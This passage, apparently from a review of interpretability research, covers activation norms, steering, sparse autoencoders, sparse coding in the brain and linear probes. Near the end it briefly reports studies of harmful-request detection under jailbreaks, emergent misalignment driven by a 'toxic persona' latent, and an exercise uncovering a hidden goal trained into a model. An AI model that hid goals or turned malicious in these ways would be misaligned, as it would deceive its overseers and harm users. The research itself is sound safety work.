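Turning keeps the norm and rotates the vector towards a random perpendicular direction v of length one:

h′ = ‖h‖ (cos θ · h/‖h‖ + sin θ · v), with θ = arccos(1 − δ²/(2‖h‖²))

For a norm of 20 and a displacement of 5, α is 0.75 or 1.25, and θ is about 14 degrees. Vardhan and Teja applied these changes at every token position in eight middle layers of Pythia-410M. They measured the increase in prediction loss and, for pairs of sentences that differ in subject–verb agreement ("The dogs run" and "The dogs runs"), how often the model gave the correct one a higher probability. The unmodified model had a loss of 4.107 and chose correctly in 89.5% of pairs.

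| Displacement | Loss added by scaling | Loss added by turning | Agreement after scaling | Agreement after turning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.368 | not reported | not reported |
| 5 | 0.700 | 3.757 | 69.1% | 87.9% |
| 10 | 3.262 | 7.061 | 56.0% | 77.1% |
| 15 | 4.600 | 7.718 | 53.5% | 67.4% |

Turning added up to 42.9 times as much loss as scaling, with the ratio highest at the smallest displacement and falling to 5.4 at a displacement of 5. Scaling hurt agreement more, lowering accuracy by 20.4 percentage points at a displacement of 5, compared with 1.6 for turning.

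The difference in loss is partly expected from the architecture, since normalization cancels scaling for the next component but not turning. The displacements also became unequal in later layers. Those that began at 5 grew to about 124 by the last layer after turning and 39 after scaling.

The result for agreement is more surprising. Turning raised the loss to almost 7.9, so the model became very bad at predicting text, yet it still preferred the right verb in 88% of pairs. Vardhan and Teja suggest that the norm encodes a word's depth in the sentence's grammatical tree. But the correlation between norm and depth was only 0.142, so the norm accounted for about 2% of the variation in depth. Scaling reduced it to 0.036, but randomly changing the norms would weaken any correlation with them. Another possible explanation is that they chose at random whether to scale up or down. If the two sentences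 in a pair received opposite changes, one could have become more probable for reasons unrelated to grammar. Scaling both sentences in the same way would test this.

The experiments covered only two Pythia models, with 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters, one grammatical phenomenon and five random seeds. The random turns may not resemble the changes that real inputs produce. In OPT-1.3B, another model with LayerNorm, turning again added far more loss than scaling. In TinyLlama, which uses RMSNorm, scaling did about five times as much damage as turning at small displacements. Vardhan and Teja suspect that the type of normalization explains this reversal, but both types cancel scaling. The typical norm may also matter. A displacement of 2 would turn a vector of norm 20 by 6 degrees and a vector of norm 4 by 29 degrees, so comparisons between models should use displacements proportional to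 the norm.

### What the norm does during steering

Probing results are more consistent about where concepts are encoded. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) studied seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using datasets about truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment. Linear probes did almost as well on vectors rescaled to length one as on the originals, so the norm added very little to what could be decoded from direction. Probes that received only the norm were close to chance.

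The norm still mattered when they steered the models. A fixed steering vector changes both the angle and the norm, by amounts that depend on the token, so Aparin and Gaintseva separated the two effects with

h′ = β‖h‖ (γs + √(1 − γ²) v)

Here s and v are unit vectors, with s pointing in the concept's direction and v in the direction of everything else in the activation vector. γ sets the cosine between the new vector and s, and β sets the new norm relative to the old one. They held γ at 0.7 and tried values of β from 0.9 to 1.2. In every test, 1.2 gave the most fluent text, measured by perplexity (the exponential of the loss), with little change in how well the steering worked. The best value may be higher, since they didn't test any above 1.2.

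Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a fixed norm leaves too little room for other information, and the arithmetic supports this. If the original vector was perpendicular to s, steering it to γ = 0.7 without changing its norm shrinks everything else to 71% of its former size. Raising β to 1.2 brings that back to 86%. If the next component normalizes its input, it removes the difference in norm, so the benefit probably comes from the steered vector's size relative to what later layers add to it.

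### Does the norm measure confidence?

A vector's length affects a model's confidence in one well-described way. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes "entropy neurons", which write mostly in directions that the final weight matrix maps to nearly zero. This lengthens the vector without directly favouring any token. The final normalization then divides by a larger number, so all the token scores shrink together. If the only two possible tokens had scores of 4 and 2, the first would have a probability of 88%. Halving both scores would lower this to 73% without changing their order. Baroni and colleagues found that these neurons were inactive in their models without normalization, as expected if the neurons act through normalization.

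Confidence depends on how much of the final vector lies in the ignored directions, not on the vector's total norm. Doubling the whole vector would not change the scores, because the normalization would cancel it. An analyst who measured only the total norm would therefore miss the distinction.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* describes how a few huge values, often largely independent of the text, can also dominate a vector's norm. For example, the vector (3, 4, 300) has a norm of 300.0, and doubling its first two entries raises the norm only to 300.2. These huge values help create attention sinks, which are tokens that attract attention regardless of their meaning.

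Evidence on whether norm tracks confidence is mixed. *Entropy and Attention Dynamics in Small Language Models* (2026) found that norms differed greatly between small models, and that a large norm didn't always mean an uncertain prediction. *From Prerequisites to Predictions* (2026) compared three types of hallucination and found that the average norm was 3.5% lower for one type than for another, and lower in 19 of 20 runs. Measures of direction showed no reliable difference between prompts. The paper interprets the lower norm as lower confidence, but it could also reflect other differences between the prompts, and the comparison doesn't show that the model uses the difference in norm.

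### Onion-shaped representations

Magnitude can also separate items that share a direction. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) studies small recurrent networks trained to memorize up to nine random tokens and then repeat them. Recurrent networks read a sequence one token at a time and keep a single running state. The smallest networks represented a given token with the same direction at every position, and marked its position by the magnitude of its contribution to the state.

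A simplified version has two tokens, A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1). The network stores the first token in a sequence at full size and the second at a tenth of that size.

| Sequence | Stored state | Second token |
|---|---|---|
| A, A | (1.1, 0) | A |
| A, B | (1, 0.1) | B |
| B, A | (0.1, 1) | A |
| B, B | (0, 1.1) | B |

A linear probe can't identify the second token. The entries always add up to 1.1, so any weighted sum steadily rises, steadily falls or stays constant down the table. The right answer alternates, so no single threshold works. But a network that outputs the first token and subtracts it can easily read what remains. Csordás and colleagues call these "onion representations" because the network has to peel off one layer to reach the next.

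They tested the idea by replacing a token in the stored state and checking whether the network then repeated the altered sequence. For one kind of replacement, they assumed that each position had its own subspace, a separate set of directions. For a second, they assumed subspaces for pairs of neighbouring tokens. For a third, they changed a token using a magnitude that depended on its position.

| Size of the state | Separate positions | Neighbouring pairs | Onion |
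|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

Only the onion replacement worked in the smallest networks. All three replacements worked in the largest, so success there didn't single out one representation. Networks with a 64-dimensional state may have used magnitude to save space, since they would otherwise need 270 directions, one for each of 30 tokens in each of nine positions.

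The onion representation is a counterexample to the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, but it comes from small networks and a task that only requires reproducing tokens in order. Csordás and colleagues did not test transformers. Normalization alone wouldn't rule out onion representations in transformers, because the information is in the relative sizes of the coefficients, which normalization preserves. The information could survive even if every vector had the same norm.

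### Degree, confidence or salience

Most interpretability work assumes that changing a coefficient changes only how much of something is present. Chris Olah includes this in his definition of a linear representation in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), where scaling a feature changes its intensity, while changing its meaning requires changing direction. Onion representations violate this rule because the same direction at a different magnitude represents a different position in the sequence.

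Even where the rule holds, "intensity" is ambiguous. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses a latent in Claude 3 Sonnet that reaches its highest values for the Golden Gate Bridge and may respond weakly to similar bridges or other San Francisco landmarks. Being about that particular bridge doesn't come in degrees the way temperature does. A low value might mean that the evidence for the bridge is weak, that the bridge is a minor detail, or that something similar is present, and each possibility needs a different test.

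| What the coefficient might mean | What to vary | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Degree | How much of the property there is | Warm, hot and scorching water |
| Confidence | How clearly the text indicates it | "The bridge", then "the orange bridge in San Francisco" |
| Salience | How central it is to the text | A passing mention, then a whole article |

These vary together in ordinary text, because an article about the bridge will name it clearly and often. A researcher therefore has to vary one while holding the others fixed.

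Anthropic took a step towards measuring salience by asking versions of Claude to rate, from 0 to 10, how relevant a concept was to a passage, taking into account how often it came up and how central it was. The ratings varied considerably even among passages where the corresponding latent was active. There was some evidence that several latents together represented a broad topic. If so, the coefficient of any one of them would be a poor measure of how much the topic matters to the text.

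Setting the Golden Gate latent to ten times its normal maximum made Claude describe itself as the bridge. This shows that the latent can influence the output, but ten times the maximum is too far outside the natural range to show much about how the effect differs between, say, half the maximum and the maximum.

A large coefficient can be an artefact of the dictionary. The vector (12, 0) equals 12 times the direction (1, 0), but it also equals 10 times (0.6, 0.8) plus 10 times (0.6, −0.8). In the second version, two latents are strongly active, although most of what each contributes cancels out. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* found that top-k SAEs represented dominant directions in this way, with different latents in each training run. Top-k training doesn't favour the first version if both fit within the limit on active latents. A penalty on coefficient size does, since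 12 is less than 20. In GPT-2, adding this penalty raised the share of the 50 most important latents that had a match in another training run from 6.4% to 94.9%.

### Reducing latents to on or off

If only a latent's presence matters, replacing its coefficient with on or off should do little harm. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues tested this on latents from Gemma 2 models in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025). They added up each latent's coefficients over all the tokens in a text, then recorded a 1 if the total exceeded 1 and a 0 otherwise. Simple classifiers using these binary values performed about as well as the best ones using graded values on tasks such as detecting toxic text.

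The result shows that graded values are often unnecessary for a yes-or-no label, but it doesn't show that magnitude is irrelevant. Magnitude still affects which latents count as on. A latent with a value of 0.06 on each of 20 tokens has a total of 1.2 and counts as on, while one that reaches 0.9 on a single token counts as off. The language model, which is separate from the classifier, may also use the graded values for other purposes.

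In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs and transcoders (which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP block's output from its input) whose latents could only be 0 or 1. They hoped to avoid a common problem with graded latents, which often make sense only at high values. For example, one latent in SmolLM2-135M responded to documentation inside Python code in the top 70% of its range, but to many unrelated texts below that.

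The binary latents were easier to describe on average, but replacing the model's activity with them increased its loss more than replacing it with graded latents. Some binary latents were also active on more than half of all tokens and had no clear meaning, whereas no graded latent was active on more than 10%. When Quirke and colleagues weighted the description scores by how often each latent was active, the binary latents' advantage disappeared in the smaller model. It remained after weighting in a single run on a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Quirke and colleagues still regard the overall result as negative, and suspect that the information once held in low coefficients had moved into the very frequent latents.

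The extra loss suggests that graded values carry something useful, but it doesn't show what that is. A binary dictionary can also represent a graded quantity indirectly. Three latents that add 1, 2 and 4 units along the same direction can produce any whole number of units from 0 to 7, depending on which are on. An analyst who looked only at which latents were on could miss that together they represent a single quantity.

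Quirke and colleagues suggest dictionaries that mix on-off and graded latents, since only some concepts are naturally graded. To test whether a latent needs graded values, a researcher could keep an ordinary SAE's dictionary and fix that latent at its average active value whenever it is on. If the rest of the model then behaved almost as before across varied inputs, an on-off description would be enough for that latent.

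## Are sparse activations found in the network or imposed by the method?

Describing a latent as on or off makes sense only if it is off most of the time. The latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) usually are, because training makes them so. That doesn't tell us whether the network's own signals are sparse, with only a few of many possible parts active at once. Neuroscientists have debated the same question about the cortex since the 1990s, and Barez and colleagues trace SAEs back to the method that started the debate.

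### Sparse coding in the visual cortex

In *Emergence of Simple-Cell Receptive Field Properties by Learning a Sparse Code for Natural Images*, Olshausen and Field (1996) wanted to explain why many cells in the primary visual cortex respond to short edges at a particular place and angle. They cut photographs of natural scenes into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and used a program to find 192 patterns that could rebuild any patch as a weighted sum. Like an SAE, the program minimized the reconstruction error plus a penalty on those weights. The patterns it found were mostly small, striped edges that looked like the ones real cells respond to.

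Physiologists had measured those cells decades earlier, and the program used none of their data, so the match was a real test of the idea. But the match doesn't show that the cortex minimizes this penalty. Bell and Sejnowski (1997) found similar edges by looking for statistically independent components, and Hurri and Hyvärinen (2003) found them by looking for responses whose strength changed little from one video frame to the next.

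A population of cells can be sparse in two senses. Lifetime sparseness means that each cell responds to few stimuli, and population sparseness means that each stimulus activates few cells. Suppose an experimenter shows 10 stimuli to 10 cells. If every cell responds only to the same stimulus, each cell is rarely active, but that stimulus activates all of them. If one cell responds to every stimulus and the other nine stay silent, each stimulus activates only one cell, but that cell is always active. Average activity is 10% in both cases. A top-k SAE guarantees only population sparseness, since it limits the number of active latents for each token but allows the same latent to be active for every token.

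The main biological argument for sparse activity is that spikes use a lot of energy. In *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, Lennie (2003) estimated that they use so much that perhaps fewer than 1% of cortical cells can be substantially active at once. Levy and Baxter (1996) had already worked out in *Energy Efficient Neural Codes* how this energy use favours codes with few active cells.

| Active cells | Information in the pattern (bits) | Bits per spike | Bits per unit of energy |
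|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.6 | 6.6 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 26.2 | 5.2 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 68.9 | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| 50 | 96.3 | 1.9 | 1.6 |

The population can carry the most information with half its cells active, but it carries more per unit of energy with 20 active. A single active cell is also inefficient, because most of the energy then goes to upkeep.

This argument doesn't apply to a standard transformer, which does the same multiplications whether an activation is zero or not. A language model would still benefit from sparse features if it uses superposition, because sparsity limits interference between features.

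### Concept cells and grandmother cells

Some of the most selective cells on record were found in people. *Invariant Visual Representation by Single Neurons in the Human Brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005) reports recordings from eight epilepsy patients. Doctors had placed electrodes in their medial temporal lobes, a region important for memory, to find the source of their seizures. The researchers showed each patient about 90 pictures of people, places and objects. They then tested the pictures that had produced a response alongside other pictures of the same person, place or object.

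The recordings covered 993 units, each a single cell or a few cells that the electrode couldn't separate. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 of the 132 responded to varied pictures of the same subject. One unit responded to seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston and hardly at all to pictures of other people. Another responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name.

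These "concept cells" revived a dispute about grandmother cells, hypothetical cells that each stand for one person or thing, such as your grandmother. Quian Quiroga, Kreiman and colleagues argued against that reading in *Sparse but Not "Grandmother-Cell" Coding in the Medial Temporal Lobe* (2008), partly because of a sampling argument. Suppose a person can recognize 20,000 things and each cell responds to just one of them. A set of 90 pictures would then activate about 0.45% of the cells, or four or five units out of 993, but the experiment found 132. If each cell instead responds to a fraction a of all the things the person knows, its chance of responding to at least one of the 90 pictures is

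1 − (1 − a)⁹⁰

This matches the observed 13% if a is about 0.16%, or roughly 30 things per cell. Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006) made a fuller estimate of about 0.5% in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*. For someone who recognizes 10,000 to 30,000 things, that is 50 to 150 per cell. So a cell found with a small set of pictures almost certainly responds to things outside the set. The researchers saw some of these additional responses directly, as when one unit responded to both Aniston and Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*.

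These estimates could be too high or too low. The researchers chose pictures of people and places the patients knew well, which may activate unusually many cells. But electrodes detect only cells that fire, so the researchers would have missed most cells that respond to one thing in 20,000.

Bowers (2009) replied in *On the Biological Plausibility of Grandmother Cells* that a cell can respond to more than it stands for. A cell that stands for Aniston might also respond to Kudrow because the two are associated, just as the unit for one word in some models of reading responds a little to similar words. Recordings alone can't establish what a cell stands for, because they don't show how later cells use its spikes. The sampling argument also applies to SAE latents, because analysts usually read only a small sample of the text that activates a latent before naming it, so the name may be too narrow.

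### Is the cortex sparse in the required sense?

Sparse coding theory claims that the cortex has adapted to make its activity sparse, not just that its activity is low. Berkes, White and Fiser (2009) tested this in *No Evidence for Active Sparsification in the Visual Cortex* by showing films of natural scenes to ferrets and rats. If the cortex learns a sparse code, its activity should become sparser as a young animal gains visual experience, and should be sparser in an awake animal than in an anaesthetized one. Instead, the ferrets' responses became less sparse with experience, and the rats' responses became sparser under anaesthesia.

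The theory also has experimental support. Vinje and Gallant (2000) found that cells in the visual cortex of awake monkeys became more selective when the animals saw a wider part of a natural scene, as they would in ordinary vision. But in *Questioning the Role of Sparse Coding in the Brain*, Spanne and Jörntell (2015) argued that very sparse codes make it harder to generalize. If two similar situations activate entirely different cells, what an animal learns in one won't help it in the other. They also questioned the experimental evidence for sparse coding and the value of sparseness as a measure.

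### What a penalty on activity can create

An SAE produces sparsely active latents whether or not the network computes with them. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) illustrates this with an imaginary network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents, one for each colour and each shape, would need two active latents to represent a blue square, while a dictionary with nine, one for each combination, would need only one.

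The penalty is lower when a single latent represents a combination of features. Suppose "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions of length one, and both have strength 1. Separate latents give a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A single latent halfway between them reaches the same point with a coefficient of √2, so the penalty is about 1.41. The reconstruction is perfect either way, so an SAE with enough latents will learn a "blue square" latent even if the network always handles colour and shape separately.

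The same arithmetic produces feature absorption, in which a general latent stays off because a more specific latent has taken on part of its direction. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, first produced it in artificial data with four known features. The SAE recovered all four when they were independent, but when one feature appeared only alongside a more general one, the latent for the general feature switched off whenever the specific one was present.

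They then looked for absorption in Gemma-2-2B, using prompts that asked for a word's first letter. One latent seemed to detect words beginning with S, but it was off for "short", and a latent for that word was on instead. The "short" latent's direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with a linear probe for initial S, about a fifth of the general latent's. But it was about five times as active, so it added a similar amount along the probe's direction. Switching it off greatly weakened the model's preference for the right letter. After the researchers removed the probe's direction from the latent, switching it off no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore still using the information that "short" begins with S, so the general latent's failure to activate was a fault in the dictionary.

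Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases where the general latents are completely off and one other latent clearly dominates. This failure is hard to notice in a safety monitor, because a latent that seems to detect deception could look right in every example an analyst reads and still stay off in some cases of deception.

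### Dictionaries that change with the seed

If a dictionary lists parts that are really in the network, training it again should produce much the same list. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on one layer of Pythia-160M. Both saw the same text in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. They matched the latents of the two SAEs and counted a pair as shared if both the encoder and the decoder vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of latents were shared, and only 30% were for SAEs with about 131,000 latents on a layer of Llama 3 8B.

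In each of nine SAEs for the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents had no match in the other eight. Unmatched latents were harder to describe on average, but some had clear meanings, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

Earlier work had been more encouraging. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust to the choice of seed, and Paulo and Belrose mention previous findings that over 90% of latents were shared in GPT-2. Those SAEs were smaller and used a penalty on coefficient size. In Paulo and Belrose's tests, SAEs were more consistent when they used this penalty rather than top-k, and when their dictionaries were smaller.

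A latent can also fail to reappear in a second SAE even when both SAEs have found the same structure. Suppose some activations are spread evenly over a plane. One SAE might cover the plane with latents at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another with latents at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Either set can reconstruct every point in the plane. But each latent is 60 degrees from its nearest counterpart, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so none would count as shared.

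Something like this seems to happen in GPT-2. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 top-k SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on one layer. On average, a latent had a counterpart in about 75% of the other runs. Most latents reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group reappeared in almost none, and few fell in between. Although the unstable latents differed from run to run, as a group they covered much the same lower-dimensional part of activation space in each run.

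The unstable latents also responded more often to surface details, such as fragments of words, and contributed less to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions. They were active less than half as often as stable ones, so Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four times as many of them, and still found much less damage to both. They then built new SAEs mostly from latents that had reappeared in many runs, and these reconstructed the activations almost as well as ordinary SAEs. Training an SAE several times can therefore help an analyst avoid many of the latents that depend on the seed.

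### Dictionaries that change with size

Stability across seeds doesn't make a latent a basic unit, because changing the dictionary size can still change the latents. Leask and colleagues compared SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents for one layer of GPT-2 Small by adding latents from larger SAEs to smaller ones. Some improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction, so they had captured something it lacked. For example, the SAE with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", while the one with 768 had nothing similar. Others overlapped with existing latents and made the reconstruction worse unless the researchers removed the existing ones.

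Leask and colleagues then trained a second SAE on the directions of a large SAE's latents, to see whether those latents could be broken into parts. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

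The paper concludes that no single dictionary size gives a complete list of indivisible units. The evidence that small dictionaries are incomplete is stronger than the evidence that the latents of large ones are composites. The second SAE was trained to find sparse parts, so it would have split the Einstein latent whether or not GPT-2 does. It also left about 45% of the variation in the directions unexplained.

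### How many latents should be active?

SAE designers also choose how many latents are active per token on average (L0). Researchers often treat this as a free choice and prefer whichever SAE has the lowest reconstruction error at a given L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) showed in *Sparse but Wrong* that a poorly chosen L0 can distort the features an SAE learns. They made artificial data from 50 perpendicular features, of which 11 were active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered the features exactly, but with an L0 of 5, every latent mixed several features.

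With the limit set at 5, the mixed dictionary also had a lower mean squared error than a dictionary of the true features (2.73 versus 4.88). If two features often occur together but the SAE can use only one latent, a latent that points between them captures some of both, whereas a pure latent misses one entirely. Choosing SAEs by their reconstruction error at a low L0 would therefore reject the correct dictionary.

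Features that rarely occur together cause a similar problem. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that a latent for French poetry might include a negative component of the Harry Potter feature, because the two seldom appear in the same text. Steering with such a latent could push the model towards combinations of features that no text produces, which may be one reason steering with SAE latents often gives disappointing results.

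In Gemma-2-2B, simple classifiers built on a few latents worked best when the L0 was around 200, while many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. The evidence from real models is weaker than from artificial data, because nobody knows how many features are active or whether one L0 suits all of them. At an L0 of 750, some latents seemed to become cleaner while others became more mixed. The best L0 also seems to depend on the task, since Chanin and colleagues found the clearest first-letter latents in the same model at an L0 between 25 and 100. Even the correct L0 doesn't guarantee that an SAE finds every feature, since most of the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on artificial data had it and still missed the rarer ones.

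### Dense latents

SAEs often contain dense latents, which are active on a large share of tokens. These could result from a failure of training, or the network could be using signals that aren't sparse. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested this on a late layer of Gemma 2 2B in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. They removed the directions of latents active on more than 10% of tokens from the model's activations, then trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had far fewer dense latents. Removing the directions of an equal number of other latents didn't have this effect, so the dense latents reflect something in the activations.

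Some dense latents have recognizable roles. Several track how far the current token is from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text. A model always needs this information, so there is little reason to expect the latents that track it to be sparse. Other dense latents affect how uncertain the model's prediction is, largely through the final normalization, as entropy neurons do.

The meaning of a dense latent can also depend on the text. Sun and colleagues steered the model with pairs of these latents and used another language model to judge which latent's examples each continuation resembled. For the pairs that steered best, when the examples came from the same text as the continuation, the judge's answer was uncertain 2 to 5% of the time, compared with 53 to 80% when they came from elsewhere. These latents may track the current topic, in which case no fixed label would fit them.

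The dense latents also tend to come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. This is a side effect of the method, because SAE coefficients can't be negative and the dictionary therefore needs two latents to represent both directions along a single line. An analyst who treats each latent as a unit would count two units where the network may have one.

### Sparse latents against simple probes

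If SAEs find the concepts a network uses, classifiers built on a few latents should work well, especially when data are scarce or misleading. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a headline had run on a newspaper's front page. For each task, they used one set of examples to choose the best of five standard methods for classifying Gemma-2-9B's activations, and measured that method's performance on another set. They then repeated the process with SAE-based classifiers added to the options.

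With plenty of balanced data, an SAE classifier was selected on 14 of the 113 tasks, but average performance fell slightly. SAE classifiers also didn't help when there were few examples or the classes were unbalanced. When some training labels were wrong, or when the test inputs differed from the training inputs, they did worse on average than ordinary logistic regression.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result for detecting harmful requests. Their test prompts came from different sources than the training prompts and used different jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's safety training). Linear probes on the full activations were almost perfect even on these new prompts. A single SAE latent couldn't fit the training examples, and about 20 latents could but did distinctly worse on the new prompts. Training the SAE further on chat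 data closed only about half of the gap.

Linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction also did worse than probes on the original activations, so the SAE seems to have lost some of the relevant information. Smith and colleagues don't know whether the SAE failed to learn the concept or whether the model has no single concept of harmful intent. The team decided to give SAE research a lower priority but not abandon it.

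### The case for a useful dictionary

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected that these experiments don't test whether an SAE divides activations correctly. Even a perfect dictionary might not produce classifiers that generalize better, because simple rules that combine a few concepts would also have to generalize better than other rules. A linear probe trained on labelled examples is also well suited to finding whatever property the labels describe. The objection is good, but it doesn't explain why the SAE's reconstruction lost information about harmful requests.

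Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that SAEs may be weak tools for acting on known concepts but are especially powerful for discovering unknown ones. A probe needs labels, so it can find only what someone has already thought to look for. For example, Smith and colleagues learned from SAE latents that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in irrelevant formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, and corrected this before comparing the methods. They think they could have found the problem without an SAE, given more time, and Kantamneni and colleagues did find similar problems with simpler methods.

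Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) give a stronger example in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it behave maliciously on unrelated questions. The OpenAI team compared SAE latents before and after such training and found one associated with toxic characters. Steering with this latent could increase or reduce the malicious behaviour, and its activity helped predict which models would show it. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) also controlled this behaviour, but with a direction they found by averaging activations, without an SAE. The steering result therefore doesn't show that the latent is the right unit, but the SAE gave researchers a readable description of what had changed.

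Marks was also involved in an exercise where teams had to find a hidden goal that researchers had trained into a model. Three of four teams succeeded, using methods that included SAEs. Searching the training data by meaning later turned out to work well too, which Marks takes as a sign that the task was easier than it had seemed.

Marks sees more promise in cases where no suitable labels exist. In one experiment, a classifier was trained to identify people's professions from short biographies, but gender and profession were correlated in the training data, so the classifier relied partly on gender. Researchers interpreted the latents and removed the ones about gender, without using any examples that separated gender from profession. Deleting gendered words also worked well, so Marks is now less confident that the method would succeed on harder problems, but still thinks the argument for it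 holds.

None of these uses requires a unique dictionary. In the plane example, either set of three latents can locate every activation, and an analyst could use either one to notice a change in the model. Paulo and Belrose describe an SAE's latents as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space. Marks accepts a comparison with clustering algorithms, which can help people make sense of data without finding its true groups.

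This defence doesn't extend to claims about what a model lacks. Some researchers hoped to list every feature in a model and so confirm, for example, that it would never lie. If an auditor searches a dictionary for latents about deception and finds none, a larger dictionary or one trained with a different seed might still contain one. Absorption could also have spread the concept over many specific latents.

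Another option is to make the network itself sparse. Barez and colleagues describe recent work that trains a language model further so that its activations become sparse combinations of an SAE's directions, while largely keeping its performance. One version also keeps those directions perpendicular, so that each activation can be broken down in only one way. The sparse structure is then in the network itself, but further training has changed the network the researchers started with.

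## Which tests carry over to language models, and what would a full validation look like?

Most of the tests described so far are easier to run on a language model than on a brain. A physiologist records at most a few thousand cells out of millions, while a researcher can record every activation in a network. The researcher can also use the weights to calculate which directions have no effect on a component before doing any experiment. The same prompt gives the same activations every time, apart from small rounding differences. A researcher can also copy the network, randomize it or train it again from a new starting point.

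Exact repetition makes one neuroscience test harder to apply to language models, though. When a monkey sees the same stimulus twice, its neurons respond differently, and experimenters use this variation to find which activity accompanies the animal's errors. A language model normally has no such internal noise, since randomness enters only when it picks a token from its final probabilities. To compare right answers with wrong ones, a researcher therefore has to compare different prompts, and the prompts a model gets wrong tend to be harder in many ways at once.

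Spikes have no direct counterpart in language models. Activations are continuous numbers that the model computes once per token and layer, so the choice between spike counts and spike timing doesn't arise for a single activation. The model's output can stand in for a trained monkey's choice between two answers, but it consists of probabilities for tens of thousands of tokens, so the researcher has to decide which part counts as the behaviour.

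Some methods are nearly the same in both fields. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), training a linear probe is essentially equivalent to multi-voxel pattern analysis, an established way of decoding brain scans. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) acknowledges major differences between brains and language models, but argues that researchers intervene on both with the similar aim of explaining a capacity by finding the parts that produce it.

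### Information spread over token positions

Spike timing has a partial counterpart in the order of tokens. Information about a passage may be spread over many positions, while a standard sparse autoencoder (SAE) encodes each position separately. The parallel is loose because attention can read any earlier position directly, whereas a neuron that adds up its recent input may retain an earlier signal only as part of a running total.

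Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, measured how much of a token's activation vector they could reconstruct as a weighted sum of the vectors before it. With 500 tokens of context, they could explain up to 80% of the variance. They included a baseline, which this figure needs because even 500 unrelated vectors would explain about a quarter of the variance in a space of 2,000 dimensions. They also compared the activations with artificial data whose statistics didn't change along the text. The number of dimensions the real activations occupied grew steadily with position, while in the artificial data it stayed nearly constant.

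They argue that SAEs assume the opposite. The loss adds up a separate penalty λR(z) for each position, and minimizing that sum is the same as maximizing

exp(−λR(z₁)) × exp(−λR(z₂)) × … × exp(−λR(z_T))

A joint probability has this form when the latents at different positions are independent and follow the same distribution. The loss therefore favours dictionaries in which a latent's activity at one token does not help predict its activity at the next, and in which about the same number of latents are active at each token. An SAE can still learn latents that stay active for a whole paragraph, because each vector already contains context, but the loss does not encourage it to. Lubana and colleagues propose splitting each vector into a part that can be predicted from the context and a sparse remainder that contains the new information.

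Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the standard SAE design but reserved 20% of the latents for high-level information. An extra loss term rewards these latents for being similar on neighbouring tokens and different between unrelated texts. Probes on the resulting latents identified the subject of an exam question better than probes on standard SAEs, and reconstruction quality was almost the same. Replacing the extra term with a simple penalty on change between neighbouring tokens lowered subject accuracy by 7 percentage points in Pythia-160M.

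These latents vary smoothly because the training rewarded smoothness, so their smoothness isn't evidence that the network has slow signals of its own. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) looked for that evidence in SAEs trained without this reward. After a latent became active, later activation vectors still extended further than usual along its direction. The effect faded faster in control texts made of sentences from different documents, so part of it came from the continuity of the document.

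They then built an SAE that learns how long each latent should last. Each latent has a running state s, which it updates at every token:

s_t = λ s_{t−1} + (1 − λ) a_t

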